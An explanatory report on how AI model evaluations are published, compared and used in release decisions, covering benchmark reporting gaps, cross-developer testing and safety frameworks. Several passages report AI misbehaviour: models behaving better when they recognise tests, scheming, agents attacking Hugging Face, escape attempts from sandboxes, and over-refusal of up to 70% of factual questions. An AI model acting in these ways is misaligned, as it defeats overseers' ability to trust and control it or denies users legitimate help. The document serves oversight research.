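About half of all outside results concern sensitive content, such as hate speech and incitement to violence, if a study that tests ten models counts as ten results. Developers also leave out sensitive content less often than any other impact. At the other extreme, only 8% of release reports mention the working conditions of the people who label training data and screen harmful material. Outside evaluators can't make up for that, because only the developer knows whom it hired, where and on what terms. A lack of information from developers also limits outside work on energy use and costs.

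The difference between 0.77 and 2.64 exaggerates how carelessly developers report. A release report scores 0 on every impact it omits, whereas an outside study entered the data only if it had tested for one of them. The release reports' average rises to about 1.7 if we count only the impacts each one mentions. Reuel and colleagues also accepted only peer-reviewed papers from outside researchers, but included developers' blog posts and press releases. Correcting for these differences would make the gap much smaller but would not eliminate it.

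More importantly, the scores measure how fully someone reported a test, not how good the test was. A useless bias test gets a 3 if it is described thoroughly, while a company that ran an excellent one but kept the result to itself gets a 0, even if the result changed its plans. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess quality and argue that nobody can until developers disclose more.

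Reporting has also declined over time, most clearly on environmental impact, where the average score was 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for those released three years later. The average for bias fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 the next quarter. These quarterly averages are shaky because some cover only a handful of models and the mix of developers keeps changing. Comparisons within one company are better evidence. Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent model in the study. Google and Anthropic followed a similar pattern.

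### Why developers test what they test

In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models, promising them anonymity. One, from a for-profit company, said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

Concern about reputation can also lead companies to work on a problem or to withhold results. Companies work hard on offensive output because a screenshot of a chatbot using a slur is embarrassing, and because toxicity is already part of corporate risk management. Bias and unequal performance are less likely to cause a scandal. One interviewee thought that companies say nothing about the environment because any figure would make them look bad. Another said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate.

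Some impacts are also much easier to measure. Developers have well-known tests for toxic language, but bias depends heavily on context, and one interviewee said there were no evaluations for it. The 465 outside results suggest that this person meant there were no good evaluations. Designing a new method takes a long time, and a non-profit developer said it lacked the research staff to do it.

Difficulty can't explain the whole pattern, however. Companies used to report their environmental impact and then stopped, although measuring it had presumably not become harder. Reuel and colleagues take this as a sign that incentives changed. That seems a better explanation than the necessary information becoming harder to get. One interviewee complained that some providers of computing power won't disclose where their data centres are, which a developer needs to know to work out the effects of its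 energy use, but that obstacle also existed in 2022.

Most of these reasons have little to do with whether to release a model. If a company runs a test because customers like to see the score, the result can help sell the model but is unlikely to stop its launch. One interviewee did give a reason more relevant to release decisions, saying that companies run evaluations so that they "can make an informed decision based on their risk tolerance". We can't tell from ten interviews how common that attitude is. Few of the people Reuel and colleagues approached outside Europe and North America responded, and the sample did not represent small organisations. The interviews were also about social impacts, and a company might well have other reasons for choosing its tests for biological weapons.

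### Why outside evaluators test the same models

Outside evaluators have more freedom than a developer's staff, but they concentrate on the same models. In the data from Reuel and colleagues, American models attract the most outside tests, followed by Chinese ones. For example, outside evaluators produced 127 results on sensitive content for the 15 Google models in the data, or more than eight per model, and one result for the only model from G42, in the United Arab Emirates.

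Reuel and colleagues think popularity is the main reason, though they admit reliable figures on the use of closed models are hard to get. Choosing by popularity makes sense for an individual team, because a flaw in a model with hundreds of millions of users affects more people, and journalists and officials are more likely to have heard of the model. An interviewee added that some regions have fewer resources for evaluation, so local teams can't easily fill the gap.

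Because every team reasons in the same way, models that only a few hospitals or a small country's government rely on mostly go unexamined. The first test of such a model could change whether those institutions use it, whereas the fiftieth toxicity test of a famous model probably tells its users very little. Reuel and colleagues chose well-known models for their own study, so they may have underestimated the neglect.

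AISI's preference for the most advanced models has a similar effect but a better justification, because any new ability to do serious damage will probably appear first in the strongest models. But older and smaller models can also do harm, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. AISI has partly addressed this by measuring how far the hacking abilities of downloadable models lag behind those of the best closed ones. In 2026 it put the gap at four to seven months.

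What evaluators test also depends on whether developers cooperate. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR's *Updates* listed ten reviews, evaluations and security exercises that each dealt with a single developer, seven with Anthropic and three with OpenAI. Google and Meta took part in the Frontier Risk Report, and METR has measured the time horizons of other companies' models, but it has most closely examined two companies that gave it access. A developer that refuses such access may therefore get less scrutiny, even if its models are just as dangerous.

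The study by Reuel and colleagues can't show how thoroughly anyone covers dangerous capabilities. They looked at reports that AISI, METR and Apollo Research had produced in cooperation with developers, but excluded those reports because subjects such as biosecurity were beyond the study's scope. Counting publications is also less reliable for these subjects. Between January and October 2026, AISI published at least seven posts measuring models' hacking abilities and only two under its heading for chemistry and biology, both on the same day in October. AISI's research agenda deliberately gives no details of its work on dual-use science, so the institute may test biology as often as hacking and publish far less of it.

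## Why are evaluation reports hard to combine, and what has coordination achieved?

Suppose an official collects everything that the developer, METR, AISI and a few universities have published about one new model. It helps that some reports cover different dangers. But when two reports give different numbers for the same ability, the official usually can't tell whether the evaluators disagree about the model or just tested it differently. Researchers blame this on how evaluation is organised. They have counted such problems quite carefully, but their claims about the causes rest mostly on argument rather than measurement.

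### Credit for new tests

Academics can publish a paper about a new benchmark they design. They get less credit for running someone else's benchmark on the latest model, even though the result would be easier to compare with earlier ones. This may explain why there are so many benchmarks, but the evidence is indirect.

Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, surveyed 61 people who worked on text-generating programs, about half of them academics. Reporting results in a paper was one goal of evaluation for 77% of them (90% of academics and 63% of everyone else). Only 19% of academics had their own team or manager in mind, compared with 53% of the others. People could name several goals, so the survey can't show that papers were the main one, although van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, later cited it as showing that they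 were. Zhou and colleagues also thought that writing for reviewers might discourage evaluators from using measures the reviewers didn't recognise. The survey is therefore better evidence that people evaluate for publication than that publication rewards novelty.

There is firmer evidence that developers ignore most of the safety datasets academics build. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) found 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. Researchers had released only 9 of them by the end of 2020, but released 59 in 2024 alone. Across 29 leading model releases, developers reported results on 14 of these datasets, and 6 of those appeared only once. The most popular, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods, appeared in 8 releases. Thirteen releases contained no numerical safety results. In 11 of the other 16,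 the developer used undisclosed test data of its own, so outsiders could not repeat those tests.

Comparing 144 with 14 is a little unfair because the models were on a leaderboard in July 2024, before some of the datasets came out. More than half of the 2024 datasets also reused older data, so the total overstates the variety developers had to choose from. Even so, an academic who publishes a safety dataset can't expect a developer to report results on it.

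*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks, rated 7 of them as popular, and found that the code repositories of 137 had gone stale. It counted 57 new benchmarks in 2023 and 18% fewer in 2024, whereas Röttger and colleagues found that the number of new datasets rose from 43 in 2023 to 59 in 2024. Both may be right, because the two catalogues had different rules about what to include.

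Evaluators also need new tests because models get too good for the old ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, describes how the best systems end up with nearly identical scores, which makes a benchmark little use for choosing between them. METR had to replace its own tasks for the same reason. We therefore can't tell from a count of new benchmarks how many the field needed and how many were made so that someone could publish a paper.

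The same pattern exists outside safety. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) covers AI models for geographic data such as satellite images. The 152 papers it reviews used 401 benchmarks between them, and about a third of the papers used none of the ten most popular benchmarks. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025.

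### One launch at a time

Developers publish most of their results when they release a new model, and they choose which tests to include each time. This makes models harder to compare. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Indian models get their best scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 published no score on either test, so an Indian ministry choosing between a local model and one of these would have no developer-published scores to compare with the local model's best results.

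OpenAI and Anthropic may have dropped the two tests because the tests are too easy for their models. But a developer can also drop a test to save money or because another test makes its model look better, and outsiders often can't tell which reason applies.

Even when two developers run the same test, they may call it different things. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used the results tables from five recent release reports to find out which benchmarks developers rely on. Before looking for overlap, it had to match "SWE-bench Verified" with "SWEBench-V", two names for the same programming test.

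Deadlines probably make reports even harder to compare. For *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who design, write, study or support evaluations. Several described tension between the time testing needs and the commercial pressure to release quickly. A team short of time has little reason to repeat last year's tests just for comparison. This link between deadlines and incomparable reports is plausible but has not been measured.

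### Terms that readers don't see

Outside evaluators test proprietary models under separate arrangements with each developer, and developers are largely free to refuse access. The arrangement can affect the result, since a version of the model with its refusals removed may score very differently from the launch version. Readers can compare two such scores only if both evaluators explain what access they had, and a confidentiality agreement might stop one of them from doing so.

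Staufer and colleagues checked how often evaluators give such explanations. They read 20 reports that developers and outside evaluators published on advanced models between 2023 and 2025, and looked for the context a reader would need.

| Context | Reports that give it (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Limitations of the evaluation | 18 |
| Assumptions behind it | 12 |
| Evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| Access to the model, computing power or time available | 7 |
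| Peer review or a quality check before publication | 4 |
| Evaluators' backgrounds | 3 |
| How the evaluators were chosen, their contracts or conflicts of interest | 3 |
| What would make the result out of date | 0 |

The three reports that mention selection, contracts or conflicts all came from developers, and they mostly describe terms for the people hired to provide a human comparison, not for the evaluators. The seven reports by Apollo Research, METR and the government institutes scored zero on this point. No report explained which later changes would make its findings obsolete (last row). This matters to anyone combining reports over time, because a developer may retrain a model or change its safeguards after a test.

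These counts show what the reports leave out but not why. One interviewee suggested that writers run out of time, or believe that enough technical detail shows the quality of the work. Neither reason involves contracts. The claim that confidentiality terms make reports hard to combine therefore still rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence, although the terms probably have some effect.

Official rules do little to fill the gaps. Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies. Only two required or recommended reporting what access and resources the evaluators had, and none of the six company policies did. Interviewees said that people mostly judge evaluators by reputation, and that other evaluators use the reports more than policymakers do.

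### Two scores for GPT-5

Differences in test settings are the best-documented obstacle to combining results. The main source is *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which gathered about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, into a single system that flags missing information and conflicting scores.

In one of the conflicts, LLM Stats, a website that collects scores, lists OpenAI's GPT-5 at 84.7% on MATH-500, while Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, reports 98.9%. On 500 problems, those scores mean about 76 wrong answers versus 5 or 6. Chance can't explain the gap, because repeating the test on a similar set of 500 problems would usually change either score by about three points at most.

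To decide which number better describes GPT-5's ability, a reader would need at least the following details.

- The exact version of the model and its reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before answering. More effort usually raises scores, especially in advanced mathematics.
- The limit on the length of the output. A low limit can cut the model off before it reaches an answer, and the grader then marks the problem wrong.
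- The temperature, which controls how much randomness there is in the model's choice of words.
- The wording of the prompt and the number of attempts allowed. A model that gets several tries at each problem will solve more of them.
- The marking method. A program that doesn't recognise 0.5 and 1/2 as the same answer will fail some correct solutions.

The system lists 213 results for GPT-5, and 202 of them lack the temperature, the length limit or both. Without these details, nobody can repeat the test closely enough to find the cause of the gap. Averaging the two scores gives 91.8%, a result that neither organisation obtained. Naming the model, benchmark and tester isn't enough to identify a single score either. Reuel, Chim and colleagues elsewhere trace a GPT-5 score of 99.4% to the same tester and benchmark.

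Another pair of conflicting scores may come from different models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Hugging Face gave Meta's Llama 3.2 a score of 20.9%, and Arcadia Impact gave it 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, the largest many times bigger than the smallest, and the label "Llama 3.2" doesn't include the size.

These omissions are typical. The researchers counted about 50,000 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a measure, and 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to rerun the test. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported a result. The developers' entries supplied none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' supplied about a sixth. Some of the missing settings may have been in the original papers and been lost when someone copied the score to a leaderboard.

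In 181 cases, more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. That proportion is worrying, but the sample is small. Conflicts make up only 7.2% of all model-benchmark pairs with more than one kind of reporter, apparently because most of those pairs have no matching scores to compare. The threshold also does not account for chance, which can easily produce a 5-point gap on a short test. The software that matches different names for the same benchmark was correct in only 77% of 200 checked cases, so it may have created some conflicts by merging two different tests.

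Recording the settings wouldn't fully solve the problem, because evaluators also use the same word for different measures. Solanke found three benchmarks that report a "safety score". One measures whether a model avoids leaking forbidden information, another combines several aspects of personalised safety with equal weights, and the third weights medical harms. Refusal rates are even easier to misread, because a rate of 90% is reassuring if the requests were for help with crimes but a serious fault if they were harmless. Solanke gives many such examples but did not measure how common they are.

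### What readers are trying to decide

Reuel, Chim and colleagues also asked people who use evaluation results what they were trying to decide, what information they needed and what was usually missing. (The paper gives the number of interviews as 10 in some places and 12 in others.) The interviewees included government evaluators, company engineers, the head of policy at a non-profit and a policy assistant in the EU. Their jobs involved different decisions, but they all had to make a more basic one about whether they knew enough about a result to rely on it.

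Technical evaluators and people who worked on policy both struggled to compare scores from different sources. Nearly all the evaluators wanted to know whether they could rerun a test. The policy workers cared more about whether the documentation explained what a score meant, and all of them wanted to know who had reported it. A regulator has reason to treat a developer's score differently from an independent tester's, even though the two may look identical in a table.

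The policy readers also had little time, and wanted a clear conclusion that they didn't have to reconstruct from technical appendices. But technical readers need reports to include extra settings, which makes the reports longer and harder for officials to use. The new system therefore displays the same data in two ways. A researcher sees that the temperature is missing, while an official sees a plain sentence saying that nobody has documented how the model was prompted.

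These interviews help us understand what readers want, but they can't show how often a missing detail has changed or delayed a decision. The researchers found participants, most of whom lived in North America, through their own contacts.

### No one's job

Each evaluator is responsible for its own tests, and it is rarely anyone's job to combine the results. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) found no central record of which safety benchmarks evaluators use, so it estimated their use from citations and the number of people who had starred each project on GitHub.

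The *International AI Safety Report* and METR's Frontier Risk Report are partial exceptions. Both bring evidence together, but they address broad questions about AI risk. A committee deciding whether to release a particular model would still have to combine the relevant tests itself.

Statistics can help combine some evaluation results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes an attempt to place many models and benchmarks on a common scale. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, B's results give a rough way to compare A with C. This method needs models that have taken several tests. The researchers left out results from scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, because a model with a special scaffold has rarely taken more than one test. Safety evaluators often build scaffolds to draw out a dangerous ability, so their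 results may be among the hardest to place on the scale.

An organisation with the job of combining results would plausibly produce more usable conclusions, though nobody has tested this. It would still have to deal with the missing settings.

### The international network

Governments have tried to agree on common methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES Network). It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that in December 2025 the members gave the network its current name and the UK became its coordinator.

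In February 2026 the network published a list of points its members agreed on. According to AISI, evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, estimate their uncertainty, report each evaluation separately, and write headline findings that non-specialists can understand. Members could agree on these methods without sharing a purpose. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) presents American participation as a way to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

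In its 2026 guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the network turns some of these principles into instructions. It asks evaluators to record most of the details missing from the GPT-5 example, including reasoning effort, temperature, the company running the model, and whether safeguards were on. It also asks them to check their early results against the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancy. If LLM Stats and Artificial Analysis had both followed these instructions and published their notes, a reader could probably explain the 14-point gap.

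Evaluators should grade every model's answers by the same criteria, but the guide doesn't require them all to test in the same way. When they want to know the most a model can do, they may need to give each model the prompt and settings that suit it best. Two evaluators can therefore follow the guide and still produce scores that aren't comparable, though readers would be able to see why.

The guide's narrow scope is a bigger limitation. It doesn't cover tests of agents, safeguards and propensities, or studies of whether a model helps people carry out harmful tasks. These are some of the tests most relevant to a release decision. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, or which practices a team should keep when it lacks the resources for all of them. INESIA's separate advice addresses the question of which practices to keep.

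Getting ten governments to agree on a reporting list is an achievement, but neither the list nor the guide comes with evidence that evaluators follow it or that their results have become easier to compare. If evaluators follow the guidance, the share of results with missing settings, as measured in Evaluation Cards, should fall well below 96.5% in the next few years.

### Templates

A template could make missing information easier to notice, because an evaluator who left something out would leave a blank field. CAISI has made one such template for evaluation reports. Members of the AAIMES Network agreed that templates help with transparency, but AISI reports that they could not agree on how flexible one should be. A rigid template would make reports easy to compare but would suit some tests badly. For example, a hacking test is hard to interpret without knowing which tools the agent had,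 but a field for tools would be irrelevant to a multiple-choice biology test. A template flexible enough for both may let evaluators omit details that readers need.

Researchers have produced templates of their own. Staufer and colleagues designed the audit card, a checklist covering who did the evaluation, what they tested and how, what access they had, what terms they worked under, and what review the work received. STREAM is a reporting standard for system cards, and AEF-1 sets conditions for outside evaluators' work. These competing templates could become a problem if each group adopts a different one.

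There is no good evidence yet that any of these has made reports easier to combine, and earlier efforts are discouraging. Reuel, Chim and colleagues point out that developers and evaluators have not widely adopted documentation that requires filling in new forms by hand. Many outside evaluators already have too little time to test a model, and filling in forms would leave them with less. A government could require a template from companies that want to sell to it or that it regulates, but this would not guarantee honest or useful answers.

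### Shared databases

Another approach is to collect published results and convert them to one format. Every Eval Ever, a community database that launched in February 2026, does this for results from several widely used testing programs. Evaluation Cards combines its data with descriptions of the benchmarks and models.

Much of the work is matching different names for the same thing and separating different things recorded under one name. GPT-4 may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". A single entry from Stanford's HELM project may contain five benchmark scores and their average. The system stores the five scores separately and marks the average as a summary, so that nobody mistakes it for a sixth test. It also keeps the original names so readers can check whether it has merged the right things.

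The database puts scores from different sources side by side, so readers can see the conflict over GPT-5, which they couldn't see from one source alone. Interviewees liked the system, and one thought it saved a huge amount of time. However, it can't recover a setting that nobody published, and its benchmark descriptions are thin, with half of the benchmarks having less than about 11% of the information that the system looks for.

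The collection includes results from 30 organisations, but the researchers took some of these from public leaderboards, so all 30 have not necessarily adopted it. The researchers planned to connect it to Hugging Face and were in contact with CAISI and AISI. They have not shown that developers now report more settings or that officials make different decisions because of it. They also worry that a developer might advertise a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, when it only means that the documentation is complete. For that reason, they don't give grades or set a pass mark.

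### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In the most direct attempt at coordination between developers, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models in the summer of 2025. Both switched off some external filters that would have blocked the tests. Each published its findings on August 27 and included results for its own models too.

In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported Anthropic's half of the exercise. They found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models followed their operator's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but refused to answer up to 70% of the questions on tests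 of factual accuracy.

OpenAI and Anthropic both tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that summer and shared their results before publication, but their numbers can't be combined directly. OpenAI ran the models with reasoning on in most of its tests, whereas Anthropic left it off in its largest set. This setting can change the result. When OpenAI tested for scheming, or covert pursuit of a model's own aims, Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than with it off.

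Neither company claimed otherwise. OpenAI wrote that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons". One of its tests replayed conversations in which people had tried to make particular OpenAI models ignore their instructions. Claude did well, but it might have done worse on conversations designed to exploit its own weaknesses.

Anthropic used one AI model to hold about 1,250 long conversations with each model under test, and another to score them. The conversations started from 250 prompts that Bowman and colleagues described as fairly arbitrary. They warned that this made the absolute scores meaningless, but thought that clear differences between models usually reflected real differences in behaviour. A reader can therefore reasonably compare o3 with GPT-4.1 within Anthropic's half, but it would be a mistake to compare a score there with one in OpenAI's half.

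The exercise produced new findings about each company's models and gave both companies scenarios they had not tried. OpenAI concluded that more standardisation and better shared software would make future rounds easier, which suggests that this one did not solve the problem. The exercise can't have influenced the original release of any model it covered, because all of them were already public. It could have affected later releases, but OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on, and that GPT-5, released before the findings came out, had improved on several of them.

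### Why some duplication is worth keeping

If every evaluator used the same tests and settings, their reports would be easy to combine, but they might all miss the same danger. Suppose each of two tests misses 30% of dangerous models. If their blind spots are unrelated, only 9% will get past both. If the second team copies the first team's prompts and grader, it may catch nothing new, leaving 30% to get past both. The matching reports would still look like independent confirmation.

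Bowman and colleagues make a similar argument about tests of how models behave in difficult situations. Designers can vary the setting, the people involved and the temptation offered to the model in more ways than any single team could explore. OpenAI likewise valued that some of Anthropic's tests covered subjects it does not usually prioritise, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing by the organisation using it. A common set of tests also gives developers a fixed target, and a model can score well on questions it saw in training without having the ability those questions are meant to measure.

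Repeating the same test can also expose mistakes. The conflict over GPT-5 was noticed only because more than one organisation had reported a score on MATH-500. The field has many different tests, but this kind of duplication is rare. In the *Evaluation Cards* data, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have results only from the developer or only from outsiders, so there is usually no way to check one against the other.

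Common standards for recording tests would therefore be more useful than a common set of tests. Evaluators can note the model version, access, prompt and settings with very little effort while testing, and the next team can then choose to repeat the test exactly or change it deliberately.

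## How is a test result supposed to reach a release decision?

A test result affects a release only if someone who can delay or change that release acts on it, however well the result is documented. Developers explain in their safety frameworks how this should happen. The procedures rely much more on people's judgement than on automatically stopping a launch when a score crosses a capability threshold, and both OpenAI and Anthropic moved further towards judgement in 2026.

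### From a hacking test to a launch

Suppose OpenAI has a nearly finished model and wants to know whether it is too good at hacking to release without extra safeguards. Two documents cover what should happen next. The *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, is the company's main safety framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, added in May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations. Together they describe roughly these steps.

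1. OpenAI describes the dangerous ability in advance. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for hacking. A model in the second tier could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model in the third could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
2. Staff run automated tests before release. OpenAI has already chosen the scores that may indicate a new tier. A low score can help to rule the tier out, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it.
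3. OpenAI looks for stronger evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, or more expensive tests by outsiders.
4. The company makes a "holistic judgment" about the tier, which takes in all the evidence and the soundness of each test.
5. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI, recommends what safeguards the model needs.
6. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and it has the power to delay a release, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.
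7. If the model has reached "High", the lower of the two thresholds in the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can't release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The company also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and which foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning.

Only the last step has a firm rule, and to apply it OpenAI itself must decide whether the model is at High and whether the safeguards are good enough. The hacking score is therefore advisory, though executives may find it awkward to ignore when they have to write down their reasons.

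OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because tests couldn't rule it out. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes an example from August 2026. Astra, then an upcoming model, did well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the higher threshold. OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical, but it paused any work with the model that didn't meet its stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. The monitoring system requires about 20% more computing power for the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

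This practice gives a developer a reason to pay for good tests, because an inconclusive result leaves it with the cost of safeguards. Under a rule that required proof of danger, the developer could release the model without them after the same result. OpenAI says it has followed this practice before but doesn't promise to do so every time.

### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, schedules the main assessment by date instead of tying it to a launch. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that only its staff use. Internal experts assess the risks and write a draft, and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any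 development or release plans that depend on it can go ahead.

The two executives normally make their decision before sending it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint some of the directors. But the board and the trust must approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on a marginal risk argument, which holds that its models add little danger because other companies' models pose much of the same danger.

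Anthropic will often release a model between two risk reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve relevant releases based on the company's risk assessments. If the new model is significantly more capable than any it has already analysed publicly, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of the model's risks.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model | Company staff, sometimes with outside testers | Company staff, sometimes with outside testers |
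| Who receives the assessment | Safety Advisory Group, then leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, then board and trust |
| Who decides | Leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also board and trust if marginal risk is central |
| Who can object | Safety Advisory Group, by recommendation; board committee, by delaying a release | Staff, by criticising the draft or reporting a breach; trust, by requesting an outside review |
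| What follows from crossing a threshold | Sufficient safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Planned safeguards for that danger; a compulsory delay only in certain competitive situations |

Neither company lets the people who ran the tests veto a release. Anthropic makes it harder for executives to hide a finding, because at least 200 employees receive the complete risk report and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic must also get an outside review whenever the trust asks for one. Otherwise, a review is required only if a risk report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version leaves out important information. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls that threshold a very high bar.

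### How twelve frameworks scored

Google DeepMind and Amazon also have safety frameworks. The best comparison that includes them is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scores twelve companies' frameworks on each of 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, it gives the reasoning and suggests improvements.

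The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria come from industries with decades of practice, so AI companies could not be expected to score close to 100%. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The gap was widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who can challenge them. The median score there was 20%, while a company that copied its best competitor on each point would get 75%. Most frameworks left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, and three other companies, not including Google DeepMind, Amazon or OpenAI, scored 25% for mentioning something similar. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit,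 which could check whether executives had followed the company's procedure.

The low governance scores are harder to excuse than low scores for, say, estimating the probability of a catastrophe, because a company can appoint a risk officer without any advance in the science of evaluation. But the scores measure only what companies have written down. A company might let its safety staff block a launch without saying so publicly, or describe an excellent procedure and ignore it. The study also predates Anthropic's complete rewrite of its policy in February 2026 and most of the OpenAI rules described here.

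Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, had already argued against judging frameworks by their rigour. On this view, an early framework is like the first version of a software product. The company tries it, finds its faults and improves it, which may reduce risk sooner than decades of research would. This view implies that critics should ask how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they eventually resolve the open questions.

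By that standard Anthropic is doing well, having issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, with a public log of the changes. Stelling and colleagues partly agree, concluding that frameworks currently work better as tools for internal improvement than as a way to hold companies to account. But the two purposes conflict, because a rule that a company can rewrite within weeks is weak evidence of what it would have done with a worse test result. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened without clear justification, and without a log an outsider can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

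### Safety cases and OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI is rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In the meantime, it has introduced new procedures, largely because its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next.

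During research, the model works inside sandboxes, which are closed environments with no live internet access. OpenAI assumes it can't yet rely on the model to behave well, so the most important tests at this stage are of the sandboxes. Teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to break out of them.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that once OpenAI's employees start using the model for practical work, it may have access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. The sandbox then offers much less protection, and OpenAI relies more on monitoring and on the model's own tendencies. A propensity test that mattered little during research could now be decisive. In the third stage, external deployment, customers get access to the model. At each stage, reviewers ask whether the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and access.

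The new procedures also include safety cases, which require a developer to argue that a model is safe before proceeding. A missing test therefore counts against the model, whereas under a threshold rule it counts in the model's favour, because the developer may proceed until it finds evidence of danger. Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that AI safety cases typically use: that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, and that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

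Suppose OpenAI's staff want to use a new model to write code with internet access. If the model does badly on hacking tests, it may be enough to argue that it can't carry out a serious attack. If it does well, the company has to show that its monitors would catch an attack, which it might do by telling a model to attempt one in a sealed environment. If the monitors miss too many attempts, the company can only argue that the model wouldn't try, and that argument is weak if the model recognises tests and behaves better during them. A result that undermines one of these arguments removes part of the case for going ahead, and when too little of the case remains, the model should stay in research.

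OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases on September 29, but they covered only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). The guidelines recommend recording staff dissent before training begins. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, they also call for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Mowshowitz would add the board and some technical staff, so that the power to block a model doesn't rest with one level of management.

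By November OpenAI had partly automated the enforcement of these approvals. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. A central system called Control Room gives the job an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If Control Room breaks down, no research job can get any output from a model. These checks make it difficult for a researcher in a hurry to skip the approval, but they can't verify that the approvers read the safety case carefully.

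The rules are looser about who reviews a move between stages. OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but it does not promise that the group will review each one.

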